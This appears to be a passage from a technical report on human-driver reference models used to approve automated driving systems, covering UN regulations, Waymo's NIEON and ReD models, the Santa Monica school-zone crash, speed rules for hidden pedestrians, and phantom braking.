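*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) was the first study to test either model on real emergencies. It tested both on 38 cut-ins in which human drivers had narrowly avoided a crash. The recordings came from SHRP2, a study that followed more than 3,000 volunteer drivers in the United States over two years. The researchers reconstructed each cut-in from video, removed the driver's braking, and kept the car at a constant speed until the model braked. The other car repeated its recorded movement regardless of what the model did. With no braking, 24 of the 38 cut-ins ended in a collision.

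The fixed-delay model braked in 34 of the events and was later than the human driver in 27 of them. Its median response was half a second later than the human driver's. It crashed three times, or in 13% of the events that needed a reaction. With so few events, the underlying rate could be from about 3% to 32%. In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways relatively fast, the situation in which fixed delays do the most harm.

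The fuzzy model never crashed. It braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds, and in five events it braked more than two seconds earlier. It once braked for a car still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the fixed-delay model does not represent a competent and careful driver, as it is meant to, and that the fuzzy model seems overly careful. They recommend adding a measure of urgency to both models, such as the time until the other car enters the lane.

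These errors affect approval in opposite ways. If the simulated driver reacts too late, it labels some preventable collisions as unpreventable, and a poor ADS may pass. If it reacts too early, it may label as preventable a collision that no careful person would have prevented. For example, a neighbouring car may drift slightly, stay in its lane for a second or two, and then cut in abruptly. The fuzzy model may slow down for the drift and so avoid the collision, but a careful human might reasonably ignore the drift.

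Two-thirds of the human drivers in the sample were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed US drivers. Olleja and colleagues believe that the sample represents average drivers or slightly worse ones, so a competent and careful model should brake earlier than they did. That makes the fixed-delay model's late braking harder to defend and some of the fuzzy model's early braking easier to defend, though not its response to a car two lanes away. The researchers excluded drivers who steered, because both models can only brake. They also excluded events in which distraction contributed.

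### How the description of a conflict changes the result

The verdict also depends on how a tester describes the other car's movement. Regulation 157 reduces each conflict to a few numbers, such as initial speeds and distances, so that a computer can vary them systematically. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) of the Dutch research institute TNO checked how this simplification affects the results.

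The researchers used drone recordings of German motorways with 362 cut-ins, 819 cases of a car leaving the lane in front of a slower one, and 482 sudden decelerations. The original drives contained no near-collisions, so they made them more dangerous by simulating each one at ten time gaps, from 2.0 seconds down to 0.2. They ran four driver models against the recorded movements and against simplified versions, and counted how often the recorded and simplified movements led to the same failures. Failures included collisions, a time to collision (TTC) below one second, and having to brake nearly as hard as possible.

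The simplification changed the results significantly, and how much depended on the type of conflict, the driver model and the definition of failure. In the version closest to the regulation's, a car that cuts in keeps its forward speed constant, while a real driver may brake during the lane change. Suppose the gap is 20 metres and the automated car is 5 m/s faster. If neither car brakes, they collide after four seconds. If only the car cutting in brakes, at 2 m/s², they collide after 2.6 seconds. Leaving out the braking therefore gives the simulated driver 1.4 seconds more to avoid the collision than a real driver would have.

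De Gelder and Op den Camp found other simplifications that reproduced the recorded results more closely. A regulator therefore has to check both the description of each conflict and the driver model, because an error in either can make a preventable collision look unpreventable.

### Waymo's NIEON and ReD

NIEON, the older of Waymo's two reference drivers, accounts for how urgent a situation is, which the UN models do not. The name stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, so the simulated driver is never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Response time is measured from the start of the driver's surprise and depends on how quickly the evidence builds up. For example, the driver expects a neighbouring car to stay in its lane. If the car swerves in, it contradicts that expectation almost at once, so the driver responds faster than if the car drifts in slowly.

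Engström and colleagues, whose work at Waymo underlies NIEON's response times, fitted a simple version of the method to human reactions in SHRP2 crashes and near-crashes. These data are more relevant than data from ordinary motorway driving, where few people have to brake in an emergency. However, Olleja and colleagues did not test NIEON, so their results don't show whether it would have matched the 38 drivers better than the UN models did.

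In June 2026, *Nature Communications* published research by Waymo and Delft University of Technology on a model that Waymo calls ReD, for Reference Driver. According to Waymo, NIEON models when a person might react, and ReD also models what the person does next. ReD uses active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats behaviour as an effort to keep surprise low.

ReD estimates what other road users intend, updates those estimates as the situation develops, and adds to a running measure of surprise when events contradict them. It then brakes, swerves or does both, and the result feeds into the next update. It can also slow down before a conflict begins. Because ReD needs no human annotation, Waymo can apply it to thousands of scenarios and uses it to assess how well its own cars avoid crashes.

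Whether a collision counts as preventable can depend on which manoeuvres the driver model includes, because a fast car can still steer clear after it is too late to brake. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is one second from a stationary obstacle when the driver's reaction time has passed. To stop in time at 7.6 m/s², the car would have had to start braking 1.3 seconds away from the obstacle, so a model that can only brake would class the collision as unpreventable. A human driver with free space beside the obstacle might steer round it.

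There is less public evidence on how well ReD predicts human behaviour. In its announcement, Waymo does not identify the data used to choose the model's settings or say how much the model's responses typically differ from those of real drivers. That difference matters because a model can choose plausible manoeuvres and still brake half a second too late. Waymo quotes Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who created active inference, calling the work a "tour de force", but this is praise for the modelling, not a measurement of its accuracy.

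### GTR No. 26 and UN Regulation 185

Regulation 157 covers only automated lane keeping. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted two closely related regulations for systems that perform the whole driving task. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, and UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

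Under the central principle described in *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), an automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. It must respond appropriately in normal and critical situations and after failures. It must also obey traffic rules, avoid collisions, and reduce the risks from its own limitations. Approval depends on a safety case, which is the manufacturer's structured argument combining evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

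This rule differs in kind from Regulation 157, which sets fixed thresholds. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The session report appears in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. This approach suits conflicts that nobody has reduced to a formula, such as a left turn in which an oncoming driver stops yielding, but it gives an assessor no fixed number to hold a manufacturer to.

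Neither text binds manufacturers everywhere yet. Under the 1998 agreement, each member country must start its own process for incorporating some or all of the GTR, and must notify WP.29 if it can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China has described a national regulation that builds on the GTR draft and adds more detailed provisions.

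Regulation 185 is still a draft in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) had reported in June that it would probably enter into force about a month later.

The drafting group has also worked on guidance for applying the two texts. One proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept, not one particular model. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking account of national differences. They could use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach, or a combination, and the guidance would not presume that any of these is better.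 If they use data on a population of drivers, they would have to select and interpret it appropriately.

WP.29's working party on automated vehicles submitted a full guidance document, dated 13 November, for the forum's 16 to 20 November session. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the document covers how an automated driving system should perform in normal, critical and failure situations, what evidence manufacturers need, and how to structure a safety case.

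Some road users appear too suddenly for any driver to avoid them, so a collision in a test doesn't always reveal a fault. A May 2026 SAE proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require a manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any collision involving the automated driving system (ADS) during its real-world or confirmatory tests. If the ADS had helped to cause the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the problem. If it hadn't, as might happen when a child runs out too late for the car to stop, the manufacturer would only have to explain what happened.

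Such an analysis is hardest for learned systems, which also need it most. An October 2026 paper from Japan lists root-cause analysis after accidents among the difficulties with end-to-end networks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An investigator who can't tell why a network braked late can't easily rule out that the network contributed to the accident. Even without understanding the network, the investigator can use a reference driver to simulate what a person would have done. That would show whether the network's reaction was adequate, but not how to improve it.

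The UK also pointed out, in a September 2026 paper, that Regulation 185 contains some requirements with no provision for assessing them, as well as assessment provisions that don't correspond to any requirement. An authority could therefore have to enforce a requirement without an agreed way to check it.

### Which human driver

No one has measured "competent and careful" drivers as a group. The benchmark could be the average driver, counting those who are drunk or distracted, an attentive driver of ordinary skill, or an expert. NIEON models a driver who is neither impaired nor distracted but otherwise has ordinary human reaction times.

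Small differences between these drivers can change whether a collision counts as preventable. If a car cuts in and the automated car is 10 m/s faster, the fixed-delay model needs a gap of about 21 metres when its response delay begins. A driver who responds 0.3 seconds sooner needs about 18 metres. If the actual gap is 19.5 metres, only the quicker driver can prevent the collision. Either driver could reasonably count as competent, so the regulator has to choose a point within the range of human ability. That choice is a judgement about acceptable risk, like the choice of braking limits in RSS.

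An assessor also has to decide when to start counting the driver's reaction time, which is difficult when visibility is poor. With the fixed-delay model's delays and braking, a driver at the Uber car's speed would have needed to notice the woman in Tempe about 2.7 seconds before impact to stop. Uber's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but that doesn't establish when a person could have seen her in the dark. The assessor has to reconstruct the lighting and the driver's view before applying the model.

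Another choice is whether to compare single conflicts or driving as a whole. Regulation 157 does both, since it classifies individual collisions and defines unreasonable risk by the overall level of risk. An ADS that never gets tired might cause fewer crashes than people overall and still hit a pedestrian whom almost any driver would have avoided. An average can hide such a failure, just as the expected reward can hide a rare disaster in training. Single conflicts therefore need to be compared even when the overall crash rate is good. The overall rate is needed too, because a car may react well in each conflict and still get into far too many of them.

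### Whether to expect more from a machine

A human benchmark allows for human limits that a machine may not share. Suppose a car cuts in from the next lane at a sideways speed of 1 m/s, 17 metres ahead of an automated car that is travelling 10 m/s faster, with the gap measured when the other car first moves sideways beyond its normal range. Under the fixed-delay model, a human driver would hit the other car while still travelling nearly 8 m/s faster, so the collision is unpreventable by human standards. An ADS that noticed the movement at the same moment, had a total delay of half a second and braked at 7 m/s² would need only about 12 metres to avoid the collision.

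It is hard to justify excusing that ADS if it hits the car anyway, because the people in the other car would suffer an injury that the system could easily have prevented. Regulation 157 doesn't excuse the ADS, which must still avoid any collision it safely can, whether or not the driver models would avoid it. The human comparison is therefore better read as a minimum than as the full standard.

There is also a case against requiring a system to prevent every collision that is physically avoidable. Such a standard encourages braking at the first sign of a drift, as the fuzzy model does, even though most drifts end harmlessly. Unnecessary braking increases the risk of being hit from behind. A very strict standard could also keep off the road a system that would cause fewer injuries than the human drivers it replaced. Machines also don't outperform people at everything. An ADS may measure a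 car's speed more accurately than a person but be worse at judging whether its driver is about to yield, as Zoox's crash in Las Vegas suggests.

A fair standard would require the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver in every conflict, and better where its sensors and brakes allow. To apply the stricter requirement, an assessor needs to know the system's actual latency and braking, and must compare the benefit of an earlier reaction with the false alarms it would cause.

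### Who builds the benchmark

Regulation 157 gives no sources for the fixed-delay model's values. Olleja and colleagues found their background in a document from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, which represents companies subject to the regulation. The fuzzy model's software comes from the European Commission's research centre. Waymo helped create ReD, uses it to judge its own cars, and is working with regulators and standards organisations on how to use such models.

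Developers have data and expertise that regulators often lack, and a developer's interest in the result doesn't make its model wrong. But a manufacturer that can choose its benchmark has a reason to choose a slow one. In the test on near-crashes, the two UN models' median response times relative to the human drivers differed by 1.2 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a car gets 12 metres closer to a collision in that time.

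Waymo has released the research code for its active inference model under an academic licence, so outside researchers can check how the model behaves. The licence doesn't permit commercial use, so a rival company would probably need separate permission to use the code for its own approvals. Olleja and colleagues want developers to validate every benchmark model on crashes and near-crashes, comparing both when it brakes and whether it crashes with what human drivers did. A regulator could go further by keeping a set of recorded conflicts hidden from developers and testing each proposed model on them before accepting it as a benchmark.

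## Whether a fast reaction excuses a lack of caution

An assessor can use a reference driver to judge how a car reacted to a conflict, but not whether the car should have been going slower beforehand. The question of earlier speed became urgent on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked hard for a child but still hit her.

### The Santa Monica crash

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report dated 3 March, gives the fullest account. Investigators had video from the car and from a school surveillance camera. At about 8:30 on a Friday morning, the car dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school, then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign in the southbound lane, to the car's left. A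 9-year-old got out of the fifth vehicle by the right rear door, on the side away from the approaching car. She went round the front of that vehicle and quickly crossed the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV.

The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) on a dry road in daylight. It braked but hit the child near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the speed at contact as under 6 mph (10 km/h). She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that police said she had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty.

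NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB's later account describes a queue of cars. In both accounts, vehicles were standing in the road near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is assessing whether the Waymo car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. It is also examining how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to the speed limit.

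The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and NHTSA has not published a conclusion. NHTSA asked Waymo, among other questions, how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children. It also requested video of the 30 seconds before contact, along with the car's planned paths and predictions. The public copy of Waymo's reply leaves the answers blank. In late November, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* mentioned both investigations but reported no outcome.

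The speed limit does not settle whether the car was cautious enough. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the NTSB has not said so, and the distances allow another explanation. If braking took up the last 3.6 metres, the car had more than eight metres after the 15 mph zone to gain speed. At a gentle 1 m/s², going from 15 to 17 mph takes 6.4 metres. The car could therefore have obeyed both limits while accelerating past a line of cars that children were getting out of.

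Waymo has not disclosed how far RL shaped the car's response, so the crash is evidence about reactions in general.

### Waymo's defence

Waymo says that the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV and that its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge. The NTSB's account of where she crossed fits this, but the agency has not yet said when the car detected her. If Waymo is right, there was no perception failure like the one in Tempe.

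The car braked hard and lost about two-thirds of its speed before contact. Waymo estimates from its modelling that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph, so if the estimate is right, the faster reaction may well have spared her a serious injury. Waymo concludes that the crash demonstrates the safety benefit of its system.

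Roughly calculated, the difference in reaction time behind these figures is small. If the braking is constant at 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The car would therefore have begun braking 2.3 metres earlier than the simulated human. At 17 mph it covers that distance in 0.3 seconds, which is a believable difference between the reaction times of a machine and an attentive person.

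Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, partly defends Waymo in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He says that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed.

### What the comparison leaves out

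The weak point is the phrase "in the same situation". Waymo's model is apparently NIEON, because the words "peer-reviewed model" in its statement link to *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), a Waymo post about NIEON. The simulated driver in NIEON does not choose a speed. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues state in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system* that NIEON is a tool for evaluating collision avoidance only, since it "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under evaluation. In Santa Monica, the simulated attentive human is therefore driving beside the queue at 17 mph because Waymo's car was. Waymo can use the model to show that a person would have reacted later, but not that a careful person would have been driving that fast.

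The approach speed matters a great deal. Suppose the child came into view 7.4 metres before the point of contact, and latency was 0.5 seconds for the car and 0.8 seconds for the attentive human. With braking at 7 m/s², these assumed values reproduce both of Waymo's contact speeds. The table keeps them fixed and changes only the approach speed.

| Speed on approach | Waymo's car (0.5 s latency) | Attentive human (0.8 s latency) |
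|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops with 0.8 m to spare | Hits at 9 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops with 2.7 m to spare | Stops with 1.1 m to spare |

From 12 mph, a car needs only 2.1 metres to stop once it starts braking. A person who had slowed to that speed would have avoided the collision that the machine, despite reacting faster, did not avoid at 17 mph. The table treats the child as standing still at the point of contact, but she was almost clear of the car, so a slower car that failed to stop might still have missed her.

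Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, makes this objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He would compare the car with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the apparent risks of a place, and he considers it ordinary for a child to step out between vehicles at school drop-off time. The car had two cues to this risk, the time of day and the passenger it had just let out in front of the school. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, and that a careful driver might have taken another route.

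Scanlon and colleagues separate the two abilities at issue. Conflict avoidance is staying out of situations in which somebody has to act to prevent a collision. Collision avoidance is responding well once in one. The chance of a collision is the product of the two:

$$P(\text{collision})=P(\text{conflict})\times P(\text{collision}\mid\text{conflict}).$$

NIEON measures only the factor on the right. Scanlon and colleagues simulated 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON prevented 10, so their collision rates were 25% and 37.5%. At those rates, a human who got into fewer than two-thirds as many conflicts as Waymo's system would have fewer collisions overall, despite reacting less well in them. The gap between the two rates is uncertain because there were only 16 conflicts.

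Waymo's research supports giving weight to conflict avoidance. Waymo reports that in an earlier set of simulations, its system prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another vehicle turn left. The system may therefore be good at avoiding conflicts in general, but the 14 mph figure is not evidence that it avoided conflict well on 24th Street.

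Koopman's objection doesn't show that the car was careless, either. The car was going 8 mph below the speed limit for the place where it hit the child, and Koopman acknowledges not knowing whether it had adapted its driving to the scene. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would also show what the child was doing before she emerged.

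### Driving for what may be hidden

An engineer can build this caution into a car by programming it to drive as if somebody were standing at the edge of every area hidden from its sensors. Each time the view changes, the planner places an imaginary pedestrian, or phantom, where a real one could first appear. It then picks a speed at which the car could avoid hitting the phantom if it moved. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) applies similar reasoning to hidden vehicles, searching for the most dangerous path one could be following.

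The simplest rule limits the car's speed so that it can stop within the distance it can see. Beside a row of vehicles, that distance is almost zero, because someone can step out just in front of the bumper. A more useful rule takes account of how long the pedestrian needs to reach the car's path. Let $y$ be the sideways distance from the hiding place to that path and $v_p$ the pedestrian's speed. If the car is close enough when the pedestrian appears, its front passes before the pedestrian gets there. If it is far enough away, it can stop. The dangerous cases lie in between, and they disappear if the last moment to brake, $\tau+v/(2a)$ seconds before impact, is no earlier than the moment the pedestrian appears:

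$$\tau+\frac{v}{2a}\le\frac{y}{v_p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\le 2a\left(\frac{y}{v_p}-\tau\right).$$

The next table gives the highest speed that satisfies this condition, for a latency of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s². The slowest and fastest walking speeds are those quoted earlier from IEEE's literature review.

| Pedestrian's speed | Two metres from the car's path | Three metres from the car's path |
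|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 26 mph | 47 mph |
| 3 m/s (running) | 5 mph | 16 mph |
| 4.6 m/s (running fast) | No speed is low enough | 5 mph |

If the pedestrian is a running child, an extra metre of space triples the car's permitted speed, so moving over within the lane can help as much as slowing down. The rule doesn't cover a pedestrian who runs into the car's side, and it assumes that the car can't see the person at all before they step out. In practice, a camera may pick up feet under a parked car or a head through its windows.

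Allowing for hidden people also means the car's belief changes less when one appears. If the system had estimated the chance of a child emerging from a particular gap at one in a million, her appearance carries about 20 bits of surprise by the measure introduced earlier, compared with fewer than seven if the estimate had been one in 100. With the higher initial estimate, the system may also need less evidence to confirm that she is real.

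### What trained models learn about blind spots

RL researchers have worked on hidden road users since at least 2018, when one team trained a policy to cross intersections with a blocked view, according to the references in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025). *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) uses RL to control a car's speed in the CARLA simulator as the car approaches a crosswalk behind a stationary vehicle. In one version, a pedestrian is briefly visible, disappears behind the vehicle and then crosses. In the other, the pedestrian stays out of sight until the last moment.

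When the pedestrian is briefly visible beforehand, a policy can remember the glimpse, but when the pedestrian was never visible, its only cue is the vehicle blocking the view. The experiment's running pedestrians move at 6 km/h (1.7 m/s), little more than a brisk walk. Under the speed rule above, a car with two metres of space could pass such a pedestrian's hiding place at 22 mph. A policy could therefore do well in this test and still drive too fast past a hidden child who runs at a normal running pace.

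Some planners outside RL now keep track of people who have gone out of view. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) gives an example in which another vehicle completely hides a road user. An existing planner, SparseDrive, stopped tracking the hidden road user and planned a path across where they were about to go. BeyondSight kept a hypothesis about the road user and left more room. BeyondSight would probably not have helped in Santa Monica, where the child got out on the far side of a vehicle at the back of a queue.

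The most detailed recent results come from a model that learns from demonstrations by a rule-based expert. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian behind it into reconstructions of real streets. The pedestrian came into view between 1.1 and 2 seconds before a collision. The expert always slowed before reaching the parked vehicle, whether or not anyone was behind it.

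After five rounds of training, the collision-free rate of the model ReCogDrive rose from 39% to 77% in open-loop tests. Most of the gain came from slowing early. Its score for anticipatory slowing rose from 0.30 to 0.63, while its score for braking harder once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.05 to 0.19. Another model, AutoVLA, showed the same pattern.

Open-loop gains did not always carry over when a model drove. AutoVLA hit the pedestrian in 36% of closed-loop runs before this training and 75% after it. Two more rounds of training, in closed loop, reduced this to 12%.

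Luo and colleagues also tested ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model passed safely in one trial out of five and the open-loop version in four. When the dummy appeared, the open-loop version was driving at 2.9 m/s and was 3.6 seconds from the crossing point, while the original was driving at 4.0 m/s and was 1.9 seconds away. With only five trials each, the difference in safe passes could be chance, but it is in the same direction as in the simulations. The version with extra closed-loop training, which had done best in simulation, approached at 4.4 m/s and passed safely only twice.

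### Too much caution

A car can avoid hitting hidden pedestrians by staying still. A third model that Luo and colleagues tested, LAW, initially had a collision-free rate of 97%, which seemed far better than the others. When it drove in simulation, it hit nobody but never got past the parked vehicle. The researchers produced the same fault in ReCogDrive by removing the training scenes in which no pedestrian appeared. Its collision-free rate rose from 75% to 94%, but its progress on empty streets fell to a third of what it had been.

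If the designer assumes the worst, the speed rule also makes the car too slow to be useful. No speed is low enough to avoid hitting a fast runner two metres away, so a car that guarded against one would have to stop at every parked van. Even the 5 mph limit for an ordinary running child would lengthen a 5 km trip along streets lined with parked cars from 7.5 minutes at 25 mph to 37 minutes. People would go back to driving themselves, and drivers stuck behind such a car would overtake it where they shouldn't.

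A designer can avoid this by weighing how likely it is that someone is hidden. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph along a 100-metre queue adds about 5.5 seconds. If a child is a hundred times likelier to run out at drop-off than on the same street late at night, slowing then prevents a hundred times as many collisions. This strongly supports slowing outside a school at 8:30, but it doesn't support crawling past every parked car in the city.

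In RL, the reward and the simulator together determine how cautious the policy is, sometimes without anyone intending it. As in the left turn, the best policy accepts a delay only if the reduction in collision risk outweighs the lost reward. People rarely step out from behind parked vehicles on real streets, so a policy trained with a realistic number of hidden pedestrians may learn to drive past without slowing. If the designer puts a pedestrian behind every tenth van to give the policy more practice, it may learn to slow for every van. For the policy to be cautious outside schools and drive normally elsewhere, the training has to make hidden pedestrians more common near schools, let the policy observe the school and the time of day, and include many scenes in which nobody appears.

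### Whether ReD answers the objection

NIEON doesn't model how a driver stays out of a conflict, but Waymo says that its newer reference driver, ReD, can. The design allows for this. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), the simulated driver favors plans that keep a safety margin and plans that are likely to reduce its uncertainty. An earlier model in the same family dealt with uncertainty where the driver's view was blocked.

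The published tests of ReD involved a car ahead that braked, an oncoming car that crossed into its lane, and a car that turned right at a junction without giving way. In all three, the danger was the other vehicle, and no pedestrian was hidden from view. The researchers adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit human behaviour in the braking and oncoming-car tests, then tried the same settings at the junction. These tests provide evidence about how people react, but not about how fast they approach a school.

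The simulated driver also has a preferred speed, which Schumann and colleagues set to the car's initial speed in the braking test. If ReD were applied to Santa Monica in the same way, its initial and preferred speeds would both be 17 mph. It could slow down if it predicted enough danger, but the benchmark for judging Waymo's car would still depend partly on the speed Waymo chose.

A further difficulty is that how careful ReD is as a benchmark depends largely on who writes its norms of the road. Schumann and colleagues found that if the simulated driver considered every physically possible movement, it would take evasive action against cars that were simply driving in the next lane. To prevent this, they made it expect others to follow the norms of the road until there is evidence that they won't, and they wrote those norms separately for each test. The simulated driver would have little reason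 to slow beside the queue on 24th Street if the norm were that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, but it would slow if the norm were that children at drop-off may run out anywhere.

ReD could meet Koopman's objection if it chose its own speed from the moment it turned onto 24th Street, and if researchers had compared its choices with those of careful drivers. Researchers could easily record drivers' speeds with a roadside camera on school mornings. If careful drivers pass the queue at around 12 mph, Waymo's car was too fast by their standard, even though it braked quickly. If they pass at 20 mph, the car was more cautious than they are and reacted faster. Riggs's remark about speeding in school zones suggests that the average driver may be a poor guide, so the researchers would also have to decide which recorded drivers count as careful.

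## Corrections that cause harm

Slowing down outside a school delays a car by a few seconds, but braking hard for a shadow mistaken for a child can hurt the people inside, and the driver behind may run into the car. How strongly a car corrects therefore has to depend on the evidence for the hazard and on the harm the correction may do.

### How sure the system must be before it brakes

Suppose the system estimates a probability $p$ that a hazard ahead is real, and must either brake hard or carry on. Carrying on towards a real hazard (a miss) costs $C_{\text{miss}}$. Braking for nothing (a false alarm) costs $C_{\text{false}}$. If braking always prevents the collision, the expected cost of carrying on is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ and the expected cost of braking is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Braking is the cheaper choice when

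$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for braking is a 1/101 chance, or about 1%, that the obstacle is real. A system should brake at that threshold even though it will be wrong about 99 times out of 100. In the earlier example of a bicycle that suddenly appears in the lane, ten out of eleven such appearances were phantoms. The cyclist therefore has a 9% chance of being real, which is well above the threshold, so the car should brake.

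Some costs of hard braking arise whether or not the hazard is real. If their expected total is $K$, the condition becomes

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}+K}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

In this example, an ordinary false alarm counts as 1 unit and a miss as 100. If a driver following closely has a 10% chance of hitting the braking car, and that crash counts as 50 units, $K$ is 5 and the threshold rises to 5.9%. If instead a standing passenger has a 20% chance of a fall that counts as 20 units, $K$ is 4 and the threshold is 5.0%. In either case the car should still brake hard for the bicycle. With both the following driver and the standing passenger, $K$ is 9 and the threshold is 9.9%, so the car should not brake hard. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same evidence can justify an emergency stop in an empty taxi but not in a crowded shuttle with a car close behind.

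The threshold for braking also rises when braking comes too late to prevent all of the harm. If braking would prevent only half of it, the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%.

The reward used to train an RL policy implies a threshold like this, although the policy doesn't calculate it. Under the Tartu team's reward, the penalty for a second of hard braking is a twentieth of the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s, so braking raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of that crash by more than five percentage points. This leaves out the reward for waypoints that a crashed car can no longer reach. The braking penalty is the same whether the cabin is empty or full of standing people.

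The simulator can also make hard braking seem less harmful than it is. If every object the policy detects is actually there, the policy never encounters a false alarm, and it may learn to brake for anything in its input. If the simulated drivers behind respond instantly, hard braking seldom leads to a rear-end crash. To teach the policy to brake only as hard as the situation warrants, a designer has to include false detections and following drivers who react as slowly as people do.

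### Injuries without a collision

On 27 August 2026, TechCrunch published an investigation into injuries among the people who ride in Waymo's and Zoox's test cars to supervise them. It used data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety regulator. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains from sudden braking and swerving. 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, attributes 16 to Waymo's driving contractor and up to eight to Zoox, and says collisions did not cause the injuries.

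Some of the braking had no visible cause. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports that one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after unexplained braking. Zoox drivers described abrupt braking for debris that did not exist. In other cases the hazard was real. Richman reports that a Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver took 175 days off work. The correction was good despite the injury if the car had to brake that hard to avoid the children, but the injury was avoidable if the car could have started earlier and braked more gently.

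Waymo pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with human operators, and Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that its fleet had few injuries over millions of miles. Both points are fair, but we can't tell from the published counts how often unnecessary braking hurts someone, because they mix false alarms with justified stops and include injuries from other causes, such as a steering wheel that turned rapidly and bent a driver's hand. They also omit every false alarm that hurt nobody. Current Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026.

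### Federal inquiries into phantom braking

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car slows sharply for no visible reason. The largest federal inquiry into it covered cruise control and Level 2 systems in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. NHTSA opened the inquiry in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates. In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The agency identified no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard to be low. It added that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a safety defect.

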